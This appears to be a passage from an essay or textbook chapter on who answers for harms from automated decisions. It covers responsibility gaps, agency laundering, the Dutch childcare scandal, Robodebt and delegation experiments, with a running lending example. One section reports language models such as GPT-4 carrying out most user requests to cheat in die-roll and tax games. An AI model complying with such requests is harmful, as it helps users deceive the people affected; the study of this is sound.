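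These provisions require more than a signature, but Green's criticism still applies to them. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had twenty hours of training, and bad advice still lowered their accuracy by about twelve percentage points, so awareness is a poor guide to performance. Article 14 does not explicitly require a lender to measure whether its underwriters catch errors, although a regulator could interpret "effectively" as requiring it.

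The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the Council agreed on fixed later dates. Under that agreement, the duties begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover.

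## Who answers when a prediction causes harm

Suppose a regulator's test shows that people who left work to care for a relative repay far more often than the lender's formula predicted. Over three years the lender has refused hundreds of them, including Joan. She asks who is responsible. The analysts reply that they fitted the formula correctly to the records they had. The managers say they relied on the analysts, and the underwriters say they no longer see the files.

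### The argument that nobody is responsible

All of these people might be telling the truth. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) named cases in which a machine causes harm and it would be unfair to hold any person responsible. He starts from the widely accepted principle that people are responsible only for what they control. Control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives in light of them. Ordinary machines cause no difficulty because the manufacturer explains in the instructions what the machine will do, and so passes control of it to the user. In Matthias's example, a man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible, but the candle's maker is responsible if it explodes.

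A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory fits neither description. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting and somebody loses a great deal of money. The manufacturer can say that the lift had changed its own settings since installation, in ways nobody could have predicted. Designers could not have ruled out the mistake, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. If the system is a neural network, programmers also cannot look up what it has learned, and can only test how it behaves. Matthias thinks society will not give such machines up, so we must find some way, in morality and law, to deal with harms that nobody controlled.

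In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) goes further, concluding that armies should not use AI weapons that choose their own targets, because a just war requires that somebody can answer for the deaths in it. He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. The programmers are not to blame if they warned of the risk, or if the machine has since learned so much that its choices no longer reflect theirs, just as parents do not answer for children who have left home. The commander who launched the aircraft did not choose the target. The machine did, but Sparrow argues that we could hold it responsible only if we could punish it, and that only something that can suffer can be punished. He compares the machine to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to fully control but too immature to answer for what they do. Part of his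 reason for requiring that somebody be responsible is respect for the dead, whose relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why, and Joan is entitled to something similar on a much smaller scale.

### Replies to the argument

Much of Matthias's argument does not apply to the lender. The lender's formula stays the same between one refit and the next, and the analysts approve each version. The managers also know a good deal about the harm they will do. Most of the people they refuse at Joan's score would have repaid, though the managers cannot say which ones. Matthias dismisses this kind of statistical knowledge because it cannot rule out a particular error. But people are often responsible for risks whose victims they could not have named, as when a builder leaves a trench unfenced. Sparrow accepts this for existing weapons, which he compares to long-range artillery, where the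 officer who orders the firing is responsible for shells that land off target. His argument is about future machines that choose their own targets for their own reasons, and a lender's formula does nothing like that.

The mistake about carers is harder to judge, because nobody foresaw it. The managers were negligent if a reasonable check would have revealed it. Otherwise, the refusals were a misfortune for which nobody deserves blame. Some philosophers argue that neither case leaves a gap in responsibility. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, maintains that people are responsible for a machine's harm if we can trace it to them, and that if we cannot, we were wrong to demand a culprit. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, likewise hold that such harms are either blameless or the indirect fault of people such as designers, manufacturers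 and regulators. They think we should worry instead about machines that impose more risk than is morally acceptable.

This refutes the idea that every harm must have a culprit, but it does little to decide a case, because nobody has settled what counts as a reasonable check of a learned model. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, raise a similar objection to Simpson and Müller (2016), who compare failures of AI to the collapse of a bridge whose engineers took every reasonable precaution. Society accepts that nobody is to blame for some collapses, but engineers have established standards of care for bridges, and lawyers are still arguing about whether anyone can set such standards for AI.

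Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, asks the pessimists to specify when gaps occur and why they matter. One possible concern is that people who cannot be at fault will stop taking care. The law can partly address this without finding fault. If the lender had to compensate every applicant whom a defective formula turned away, it would have a reason to test its formulas, and Joan would be compensated. Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, replies that a responsibility gap that troubles nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. Champagne may be right about what the words mean, but something regrettable can still be worth accepting.

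Compensation would not tell Joan why the lender refused her, however. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that blame is only one of the things that can go missing, and they distinguish four gaps:

- A *culpability gap* exists when people can legitimately escape blame for a harm because they could neither predict nor prevent it.
- A *moral accountability gap* exists when people cannot explain their own decisions to one another. A doctor may be unable to give a patient the reasons for a diagnosis that came from software.
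- A *public accountability gap* exists when public bodies cannot explain their decisions to citizens, often because discretion has moved from caseworkers to programmers and private contractors.
- An *active responsibility gap* exists when the people who build or use a system do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. One example is a manager who sincerely believes that limiting a product's bad effects is not her job.

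None of these requires a machine that learns. Large organisations have long had what political theorists call the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that none of them seems answerable for it. The division also limits Tigard's argument. It may show that nobody deserves blame for Joan's refusal, but the call-centre worker still can't explain the refusal to her.

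Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that a loss of responsibility is sometimes a benefit, although most writers on the subject treat any such loss as harmful. His argument concerns choices in which moral duties conflict and every option involves some wrong. For example, a doctor who can save only one of two patients, aged 80 and 50, fails the other. People cope with such choices by persuading themselves that they were not tragic, by passing them to someone else, or by making them and living with the consequences. Another person who takes over the choice also takes on its burden. Passing the choice to a machine may remove some of that burden, but only if we accept that nobody is then fully responsible.

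Danaher claims only that this is sometimes worthwhile, and he grants that some designs make the burden heavier. The machine may relieve the doctor at the bedside, but somebody still has to decide how it will choose between the two patients, or at least decide to use a machine that has learned to choose in some way, and that decision is tragic too. The argument does little to defend the lender, because its managers were weighing Joan's interests against the company's money, which is not a tragic choice.

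### Agency laundering

Often someone is responsible, but other people cannot see it. In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2021, based on their 2019 article), Rubel, Castro and Pham call one way of causing this "agency laundering". Their opening example, which involves no computer, is a university department chair who wants to abolish a subject but fears a quarrel. The chair gives the decision to a committee of people known to want the same thing. When colleagues complain, the chair tells them that the committee decided.

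On their definition, a person or organisation launders its agency when:

1. it is morally responsible for some area of activity;
2. it gives another person, process or thing a part in causing what happens there;
3. it credits that other party, openly or by implication, with qualities that matter morally, such as neutrality or reliability;
4. by doing this, it obscures how far it is itself the cause;
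5. as a result, it fails to account adequately for events for which it is responsible.

The fifth condition separates laundering from honest delegation. Another chair might give the same decision to a committee because they believe in democratic government, even though they know how it will vote. That chair only has to explain why the committee exists, and can do so truthfully.

The school district in Houston, Texas, used EVAAS, a statistical system that estimates a teacher's effect from pupils' test scores, when deciding which teachers to dismiss. The district was responsible for dismissals (condition 1), and it let the scores help determine them (condition 2). It defended EVAAS as a reliable measure of pupils' progress (condition 3). A reliable measure of pupils' progress would still not measure a teacher's contribution to it. The American Statistical Association had noted in 2014 that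 most studies find teachers have only a marginal effect on such test scores. According to Rubel and colleagues, the district's talk of reliability obscured its own decision to dismiss people for results they did not control (condition 4). Teachers therefore heard that they were ineffective, which their scores could not establish (condition 5). They also could not check their scores, because recalculating one meant recalculating everybody's. In 2017, after a federal judge allowed the teachers' due process claim to go to trial, the district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

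The fourth condition is the least certain here. The district said openly that it was using the scores, and its officials may have confused the two quantities. The definition doesn't depend on intent, so an honest mistake can count as laundering, even though the word suggests a crime. The definition is a better test of whether the teachers could find out why they lost their jobs than of the district's motives.

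Eric Loomis challenged his prison sentence in Wisconsin because the judge had seen his score from COMPAS, software that estimates the risk of reoffending. The state supreme court upheld the sentence in 2016, but it barred judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required judges who consider it to give independent reasons for the sentence. Rubel and colleagues conclude that this was not laundering, since the judge still had to account for the sentence. They concede that a judge might follow the score and think of other reasons afterwards, in which case the written reasons would conceal the software's influence rather than the judge's.

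The lender's refusal of Joan meets all five conditions if its managers handle it in the usual way. They are responsible for deciding who gets a loan, and they let the score settle applications. Their website calls the score objective. The refusal email mentions only an "automated assessment", which hides the managers' choice of 0.80 and their decision to leave the borrower's interests out of the calculation. If Joan asks why, the lender cites her five months in the job. A manager could instead tell her that the lender refuses everyone below 0.80 because a default costs it four times what a repaid loan earns. Joan might be furious, but she would know that the managers were responsible for the refusal.

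Laundering is a kind of responsibility shifting, but it takes more than the way of talking that Chowdhury objects to, because somebody must first have given the machine a real part in the outcome. It also differs from a responsibility gap, in which nobody is responsible, because the launderer is responsible and has made that harder to discover. People can exploit the resemblance between the two. Rubel and colleagues imagine a company that sells a robot toy without properly testing whether it might knock over a toddler. If the toy injures a child and the company says that machine learning is too opaque for anyone to have anticipated it, the company is using the idea of a gap to launder its agency.

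*The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) recounts how Air Canada tried a cruder version of this argument. After its chatbot gave a passenger wrong advice about bereavement fares, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and awarded the passenger C$812. It was an easy case, with a single victim, a small loss and an obvious cause.

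### Moral crumple zones

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) uses the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. This protects the system and the organisations behind it at the expense of the nearest human operator.

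In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Uber switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, and relied on the person behind the wheel to intervene. The driver was watching a television programme on her phone. Federal investigators named her inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber's risk assessment and its failure to guard against drivers' complacency. Prosecutors decided that the company was not criminally liable. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was at fault, but little criminal blame went to anyone else.

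Laundering shifts blame from people to a machine, while a moral crumple zone shifts it from a machine and the people who control it to the person working most closely with it. The lender could do either, and both would protect the people who chose 0.80. A manager who tells Joan that the system declined her shifts responsibility to the software. While underwriters still clicked "decline", the same manager could have said that an underwriter had reviewed her file, which shifts responsibility to someone who had four minutes and a preselected answer.

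Medsker and Virmani argue that a required review step often gives an organisation both a legal defence and a reviewer to blame. They want reviewers to have time, information and the power to refuse, and they want the software to enforce a refusal. An underwriter with all of this could fairly answer for a bad decision.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays working parents part of the cost of childcare in advance, based on their estimated income. In 2013, news reports revealed that a gang had been bringing people from Bulgaria to claim other Dutch benefits fraudulently, and politicians demanded tougher checks. That year the tax authority's benefits office began using a risk classification model to choose which childcare claims to examine. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model learned from correct and incorrect past claims and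 gave each new claim a risk score. One of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

Officials then reviewed the claims with the highest scores. Amnesty reports that officials received no information about why the model had scored a claim as risky, so they had to work out what might be wrong with it. Parents, too, often could not tell from the office's letters which document was missing.

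The score only selected claims for checking, and most of the damage came afterwards. The office read the law as all or nothing, so a mother who could not prove she had paid a few hundred euros of her own share had to return the whole year's allowance, which could exceed €10,000. The office also classed many parents as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence, and then refused them affordable repayment plans. Families lost savings, jobs and homes. Single parents and people with a migration background were heavily overrepresented among them. The model did not select every victim. In 2014 a fraud team stopped payments to about 300 families because they used a childminding agency in Eindhoven that the team suspected of fraud.

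Almost every institution involved contributed to this, and each could blame another. Parliament had passed a strict law and called for severity. Ministers had promised to recover money. Managers had commissioned the model, and caseworkers applied the rules to the files it selected. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. Some insiders had objected. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the benefits office, wrote in a memo that the office had treated the Eindhoven families wrongly and should compensate them, but her superiors did not act on it.

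In its December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee concluded that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law, and it criticised ministers, officials, Parliament and the courts. Mark Rutte's government resigned in January 2021, but he also led the next one. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. The Data Protection Authority fined it €2.75 million, which it paid out of public money. In February 2024 a second parliamentary inquiry found that lawmakers, government and the courts had failed, and warned that the same could happen again.

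Redress has been slow. The government promised €30,000 to every parent it recognised as a victim, and later added debt relief and payments to their children. About 69,000 parents had applied by the deadline at the end of 2023. By 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000 of them, but many whose losses exceeded the flat payment were still waiting for a decision on the rest.

Matthias's argument explains little of this. People chose nationality as an input, withheld the reasons for a score from the officials who had to act on it, and read the law as harshly as it allowed. The inquiries found so many people responsible that each bore little of the blame, and for years it was the parents who answered for the system's mistakes. This comes closest to what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call a public accountability gap, and the model widened it by adding a step that neither caseworkers nor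 parents could question.

Australia's Robodebt scheme did comparable damage without any learned prediction. From 2015 the government took people's yearly income from tax records, divided it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with the income they had reported while on benefits. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then spent six months unemployed appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those for which they had truthfully reported no income. The government demanded the supposed overpayment back unless the person could disprove it. In 2019 it conceded that a debt based only on such averaging was unlawful. A court later found that it had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people, and a royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "crude and cruel". In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.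 Anybody could have foreseen the errors with simple arithmetic, and government lawyers had advised in 2014 that such averaging might not be lawful.

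## What people do when they can delegate a moral choice to a machine

The officials behind the Dutch and Australian schemes had political reasons for pursuing debts, so we cannot tell from their conduct how much difference a machine made. Economists and psychologists try to isolate that difference in small games played for real money, in which some people act for themselves and others act through a machine. They measure whether people choose to delegate, how they behave when they do, and how others judge them afterwards. A result about one of these is weak evidence about the others, because someone may delegate for innocent reasons and still behave worse, or behave worse and still take the full blame.

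### Cheating by instruction

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Nature, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues used a standard test of honesty in which participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and reported each one. They earned one cent for reporting a 1, two cents for a 2 and so on, up to 60 cents in total. In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 Americans either to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a simple program that would report for them. Honesty depended heavily on how people gave their instructions.

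| What the participant did | What counted as honest | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| Reported the rolls in person | Every report matched the roll | About 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each face of the die | Rules that reported every roll as it fell | About 75% |
| Chose one of three sets of example reports to train the program | The accurate set | About 50% |
| Set a seven-position dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | The accuracy end of the dial | About 15% |

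In a second study, with 801 people, those in the delegation groups could choose to report for themselves instead. The percentages among those who delegated were almost the same as in the first study.

The researchers attribute the pattern to plausible deniability. People pass up profitable lies partly because they don't want to see themselves as liars. Someone who wants the program to cheat by following explicit rules has to tell it to report a 1 as a 6, whereas someone who turns the dial towards profit never mentions a false report and can believe that they only asked for a good result. A lender's managers are in a similar position when they ask for a model that maximises profit. None of them has to write a rule against people who left work to care for a parent, even if the model ends up applying one.

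This explanation fits the order of the results but does not account for all of them. Writing rules leaves no room for denial, yet honesty still fell by 20 percentage points, which the researchers had not expected. The evidence for the mechanism is also indirect, because the researchers found no clear pattern when they asked participants about guilt and other moral emotions. The dial result is hard to interpret because only one of the seven positions counted as honest, so people who turned it at random would have been honest about 14% of the time, close to the observed figure. Random turning cannot fully explain the result, however. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, between a third and a half of those who cheated with the dial cheated as much as possible, compared with the one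 in six expected by chance.

People now mostly instruct machines in ordinary language. When 390 participants wrote instructions for both a chatbot and a human agent, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no evidence that people asked the chatbot to cheat more. A further experiment used a tax game in which the "tax" was a donation to the Red Cross. Participants intended slightly more cheating by machines in this game. On average, they wanted machines to declare 83% of their income and human agents to declare 85%. The large effects in the first two studies therefore seem to come more from the vague ways of giving instructions than from the use of a machine.

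The agents themselves differed much more. Human agents could earn a bonus by doing what the instruction's author wanted, but they carried out only 42% of the requests for full cheating in the die game and 26% in the tax game. GPT-4 carried out 93% and 61%. An institution that replaces human agents with software can lose the check that their refusals provide, even if people's requests get no worse.

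The researchers got similar results from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. When they added warnings to the prompts in the die game, these three models mostly kept cheating under every warning except an explicit ban on misreporting the rolls, placed at the end of the user's own instructions. A user who wanted to cheat would be unlikely to add that ban. All four models date from 2023 and 2024, so these rates are a poor guide to how current models behave. Two studies registered in 2026 plan related tests but have not reported findings in their registrations. Hua and Innes (2026), in *AI as an Agent*, plan to have ChatGPT 5 divide money on behalf of one of two people, and *Moral Decision-Making Without Self-Image* will give language models and people the same kind of allocation problem. Both concern sharing money rather than obeying a request to cheat. The studies of the dial and the training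 data used simple algorithms, so their results do not depend on any language model.

### Moral wiggle room

Plausible deniability is one form of what Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) called moral wiggle room. They argued that many people act fairly because they want to appear fair, to themselves or to others, and become selfish when the situation obscures the link between their choice and the harm. They tested this with versions of the dictator game, in which one person decides how to split some money and the other has to accept. *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2018) reports that in one version, 26% of dictators chose the selfish split when they decided alone, but 65% did when it took effect only if a second dictator also chose it. Either dictator could have guaranteed a fair split, but each could also see the outcome as partly the other's doing.

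Machine learning gives people an excuse to act selfishly when a model learns from many people. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality*, had students each make 30 choices between two ways of dividing money with a partner. An algorithm then learned from these choices and made a 31st, which determined half of what the pair earned. When the algorithm learned only from a student's own choices, students chose the selfish option 66% of the time in games where their interests conflicted with their partner's. When it also learned from the choices of 99 other people, they chose the selfish option 80% of the time.

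A dictator whose choices make up 1% of the data gains almost nothing later from training the algorithm well or badly. To test whether money explained this result, the researchers added a group whose choices alone trained an algorithm that decided for another pair. These dictators had full responsibility for the training but no money at stake in it, and they chose selfishly 69% of the time, much like the first group. In a fourth group, two dictators each supplied half of the data, and the rate was 80%, the same as when dictators shared the training with 99 others. Each group had only about 30 dictators, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the comparison makes responsibility a better explanation than money.

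The underwriters whose 40,000 approvals trained the lender's first model also each supplied a small share of the data, but they did not know they were training a model. The finding is more relevant to an underwriter today who knows that the model will be retrained on their decisions.

In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman (2025) tested whether people use a machine to relieve themselves of responsibility for a decision even when the machine does not influence it. Participants divided $10 with a stranger and could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by telling the recipient a payment code. Using ChatGPT made the experiment much longer, but about 35% did so, and they gave significantly less. In a control condition, an ordinary computer program followed the same steps, which let the researchers separate the effect of an apparent agent from the effect of distance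 alone.

Participants chose whether to involve ChatGPT, and those the researchers classed as prosocial were more likely to do so. Such people would normally give more, which suggests that the people who involved ChatGPT were not meaner to begin with. Participants who thought ChatGPT bore more of the responsibility were also more likely to use it. They were shifting responsibility to the machine but delegating hardly any of the decision, since it only delivered the result.

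The main contrary finding comes from Kirchkamp and Strobel's own experiment, which had 399 participants. Dictators chose between an equal split and one that gave them slightly more and the recipient much less. Some decided alone, some with another person, and some with a computer that chose the selfish split as often as earlier human dictators had. With either kind of partner, the selfish split took effect only if both chose it. Kirchkamp and Strobel expected people to feel more responsible with a computer than with a human partner, because a computer cannot really share the blame. On a scale from 0 to 100, however, people with a computer partner felt only about 2 points less responsible for the outcome and about 1 point more guilty. Neither difference was statistically significant, nor was the difference in selfish choices.

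This null result counts against the idea that sharing a decision with a machine makes people feel less responsible than sharing it with another person does. The computer still seems to have reduced feelings of responsibility about as much as a human partner did, since dictators who decided alone felt about 14 points more responsible than those with a human partner. The result on selfish choices is less informative, because these did not differ significantly even between people deciding alone and people deciding together, where Dana, Weber and Kuang had found a large gap. The computer was also fully transparent, which leaves less room for excuses than an opaque system would.

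People with a computer partner did differ on one measure, feeling about 19 points more responsible for the other dictator's earnings. This is unsurprising because the other dictator had no say in that condition. The choice of measure evidently matters. A conference abstract by Strobel and Kirchkamp (2017) reported a strong effect on perceived responsibility, but the later versions of the paper report none.

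### When delegation makes people more generous

Inês Terrucha and Nils Köbis found that people made more prosocial choices in the dictator game when they delegated to a machine agent than when they played it themselves. Participants wrote the agent's rules, set its goal, chose its training data or wrote its prompt. These are the first results of a study designed for 3,200 participants, as reported by the researchers' centre, RC Trust (2026). Only a player's conscience discourages selfishness in this game, so if machines simply gave people an excuse to be selfish, delegation should have made them less generous.

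The same study found that people cooperated less through agents in three games where the outcome also depends on what the other player does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, although both would do better if neither did. In the Stag Hunt, cooperating earns a player more only if both do it, and in the Snowdrift Game, each would rather leave the work to the other. Players might cooperate less because they expect other people's agents to act selfishly, even if they care just as much about the other player. In all four games, people were more likely to delegate again if delegating had earned them more money.

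Terrucha and Köbis's result for the dictator game seems to conflict with Tontrup and Sprigman's. A difference in design might explain this. Terrucha and Köbis's participants had to specify how their agent would behave, while Tontrup and Sprigman's chose the sum themselves and ChatGPT only delivered it. Writing down a policy may make people think about what they would be willing to defend, but this cannot be true in general, because people in the die game became less honest when they wrote explicit rules.

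Delegation can also help a group of players. In *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (2021), participants paid into a common fund to avert a loss that threatened them all. Participants in one group chose one of five agents before play began, then watched it play. Some agents always paid a fixed amount or nothing, and others responded to what the rest of the group had paid. The agents were named only by letters, so nobody could choose one because its name sounded fair. A review, *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), describes related experiments in which participants could revise their agent's strategy. They kept aiming for the target, and a bad first round seemed to affect them less than it affected people playing in person. Committing to a plan in advance may protect cooperation from a moment of anger or panic, but it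 would not help Joan, because she has no part in choosing the lender's policy.

### Who chooses to delegate

In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) gave 5,639 people in two studies a moral choice that did not affect their own pay. It is one of the largest experiments on the subject. Participants could let $5 go to a charity that would protect one child with a mosquito net, or switch to a $7 donation that would provide seven children with vitamin A. Before choosing, some could delegate the decision to an AI, and others to another participant, whose own choice would then apply. Those who delegated would never learn the result. The researchers carried out the decisions of about one participant in ten.

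In the first study, mostly of students in Karlsruhe, 17% delegated when offered an AI and 6.75% when offered a person. In larger samples from Germany and the United States, which included people who knew their decision was hypothetical, 27.8% delegated when offered an AI and 18.3% when offered a person. Delegation to the AI was more common when the donation was real (29.7%) than when it was hypothetical (25.9%), while delegation to a person was less common when the donation was real (15.9%) than when it was hypothetical (20.7%).

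Hüholt and Szech think that the AI makes it easier to avoid responsibility because its abilities are uncertain, which lets people convince themselves that it will choose well. Participants rated its ability to make moral decisions at 2.81 out of 5 when they could delegate a real decision to it, and at 2.63 when the decision was hypothetical. Among those offered a human delegate, the rating was 2.47 in both cases. The researchers assigned these conditions at random, so the difference cannot come from participants' existing attitudes. It is small, though, and even the highest average was below the midpoint of the scale.

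A less suspicious explanation is that people facing a real decision want it to go well. An AI might know something about charities, while a stranger picked at random has no obvious advantage over the participant. In the first study, 44% of those who delegated to the AI said that it would make a better decision. Only 19% said that they wanted to hand over responsibility, compared with 44% of those who delegated to a person, though that second figure is rough because only about 27 people did so. Hüholt and Szech interpret the talk of better decisions as self-deception. They may be right, but their theory is hard to refute if it is supported both when people admit wanting to avoid responsibility and when they don't. The comparison between real and hypothetical decisions is better evidence for self-deception than the reasons people gave.

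Other experiments don't show a general preference for machines. In one by Gogoll and Uhl (described by Kirchkamp and Strobel), 73% of people delegated a decision affecting someone else to a human and only 27% to a computer that matched human behaviour, a case of algorithm aversion. In *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022), 56% delegated to a machine and 46% to a person, a difference that could easily be chance. Köbis and colleagues found that about half of people delegated regardless of the method available, although the researchers had predicted that more would do so with the dial or the training data, which offered better excuses. People may therefore use an excuse once they have one without going out of their way to get it.

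### Whether delegation reduces blame

In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) found that people who let someone else make an unfair decision received less punishment for it. Feier and colleagues asked whether delegating to a machine would reduce punishment as much. Each of their 149 participants solved logic puzzles, then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's pay. The other participant could raise or lower the decider's earnings by up to €4, depending on the decision and its result.

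After a failure, people rewarded someone who had delegated to a machine with about €1.30 on average, compared with about €0.85 for someone who had relied on their own work. When the delegate was a human, the figures were €0.83 and €0.73. Only the first difference was significant, and the researchers concluded that machines may help people evade punishment. But they tested the two differences separately, and a significant difference can be close in size to one that is not significant. People who delegated to a machine also received about €0.32 more after a success, though this difference was not significant. This pattern suggests mild approval of using the machine more than a special excuse for failure.

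However, some evidence suggests that people look less favourably on moral choices delegated to machines. Observers in Gogoll and Uhl's experiment rewarded people more for delegating to a person than to a computer, whatever the outcome. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026), 1,153 people in Britain rated how socially appropriate it was to divide £10 in each of eleven ways. Participants earned a bonus for matching the most common answer, so their ratings reflect what they thought most people believed. They rated eight of the eleven divisions less appropriate when a language model had made them on a person's behalf. The eight included an equal split, so participants were not objecting only to greed.

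Their second experiment, with 1,505 Americans, used a game in which one player makes an offer and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. Participants thought rejecting a stingy offer was no more appropriate when it came from a machine than when it came from a person, but they were more accepting of someone who rejected a generous offer if it came from a machine. Both experiments measured opinions about the act, and people could dislike what a machine did without punishing the person who used it.

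Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, found that people treat even basic AI assistants as sharing responsibility with their users, and give active assistants more credit than blame. Such an assistant would take part of the credit for success but do little to protect its user from blame for failure. Together, these results do not establish that delegating to a machine lowers the blame a person receives. If it does in some settings, the effect is probably small, and none of the studies identifies those settings.

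### From small games to institutions

Sixty cents is a small reward for lying, and people might behave differently when a job or a mortgage is at stake. Köbis and colleagues cite earlier research in which cheating in the die game was correlated with fare-dodging and deceptive selling, so the game is some guide to conduct outside the laboratory. But those comparisons involve individuals who keep what they gain. The lender's managers are spending other people's money and are overseen by lawyers and auditors, and a machine may keep a better record of the instructions it receives than a colleague would.

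The evidence on willingness to delegate is the least useful for understanding institutions. The managers at Joan's lender automated refusals to save time, and the underwriters had no say. Nobody there handed over her application to escape a painful choice. The lender could still have bought its model even if everyone in Hüholt and Szech's experiment had preferred to decide for themselves.

The findings on conduct are more relevant, because institutions routinely give software a goal without specifying the method. Köbis and colleagues cite rent-setting software from RealPage, a company the US Justice Department accused of unlawful price-fixing in 2024. Cases like this show that a profit goal can lead to harmful methods, but they cannot show that managers chose a vague goal to avoid responsibility. The die game also differs from lending because it has a correct answer that every participant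 has seen. There is no such answer for how much weight the lender's managers should give a borrower's interests, so a manager who asks for maximum profit isn't lying, and the game's rates of cheating do not apply to lending.

Responsibility could be more diluted in an institution than in the laboratory. One other contributor was enough to make Klockmann's students more selfish, and the lender has analysts, managers, underwriters and investors. The laboratory is probably a poor guide to blame, because the people handing out rewards and punishments knew exactly what kind of delegate was available and how each outcome would affect them. Joan knows only that an "automated assessment" refused her, and the lender can choose to tell her nothing more.

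The lender could run a more relevant experiment on its own managers. It could ask half to set a profit target for the model and the other half to write down which applicants they would be willing to refuse and why, then compare the applicants refused under each approach.

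## Errors that are never discovered because no outcome is recorded

By comparing two lists of refused applicants, the managers could see whom each approach turns away, but not which refusals were mistakes, because a person who gets no loan has no chance to repay one. This is one of several ways a decision changes the data used for later decisions. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, reviewed 27 papers on these feedback loops and sorted them by the part of the prediction cycle that the decision alters.

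| Loop | What the decision changes | How it could happen at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who applies | People like Joan hear that the lender refuses them, and stop applying |
| Individual | A person's real circumstances | Without a van, Joan earns less and can carry less debt |
| Feature | The recorded details about a person | Repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score |
| Model | Which cases enter the training data | The analysts learn how approved applicants turned out, and nothing about the rest |
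| Outcome | The result that the model forecasts | A higher interest rate makes a default more likely |

One refusal can set off several of these loops at once. People may also deliberately react to a lender's rules, for instance by opening extra credit lines to improve their records. Pagan and colleagues call such loops adversarial. They find that a loop can reduce, preserve or strengthen a bias.

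An error can last even when nothing amplifies it and the forecast does not help to cause the outcome. Selective labels belong to the model loop, which in policing can amplify small differences between districts. The outcome loop covers forecasts that help to cause what they forecast.

### What the lender's records can show

Outcomes can be missing for most of the cases in a dataset. *Hidden Tails* (2026) assembled 390,644 loan applications from 2012, using files published by the American online lender LendingClub. LendingClub had refused 337,277 of them, or 86%, so nobody knows how those loans would have turned out.

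Let X be an applicant's recorded details, D the decision (1 if the lender approves, 0 if it refuses) and Y the outcome (1 if the borrower repays, 0 if not). The lender wants to know P(Y = 1 | X), the chance that a person with details X would repay. Its records contain Y only where D = 1, so they show only P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), the repayment rate among approved applicants with those details.

The two quantities are equal if, among people with the same recorded details, approval is unrelated to whether they would repay. Statisticians then say the outcomes are missing at random. To estimate the rate from its records, the lender must also have approved some people with those details, a condition known as overlap.

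The first condition fails when underwriters know more than the file contains. Suppose 100 applicants have identical records. Fifty left their last job for a reason that no longer applies, and 90% of these would repay. The other fifty have unstable work, and 50% of them would repay, so the true repayment rate for all 100 is 70%. If an underwriter calls all of them and lends only to the first fifty, the records will show a 90% repayment rate. Analysts who don't know about the calls will then give all 100 applicants a 90% chance of repaying.

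Past discrimination can make a model too generous to the group that was discriminated against. If underwriters held immigrants to a higher standard on factors not recorded in the file, the few immigrants they approved would repay unusually well, and a model fitted to those loans would overestimate how well other immigrants would repay. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2020) shows that selective labels, meaning outcomes recorded only for approved applicants, can reverse a past bias in this way.

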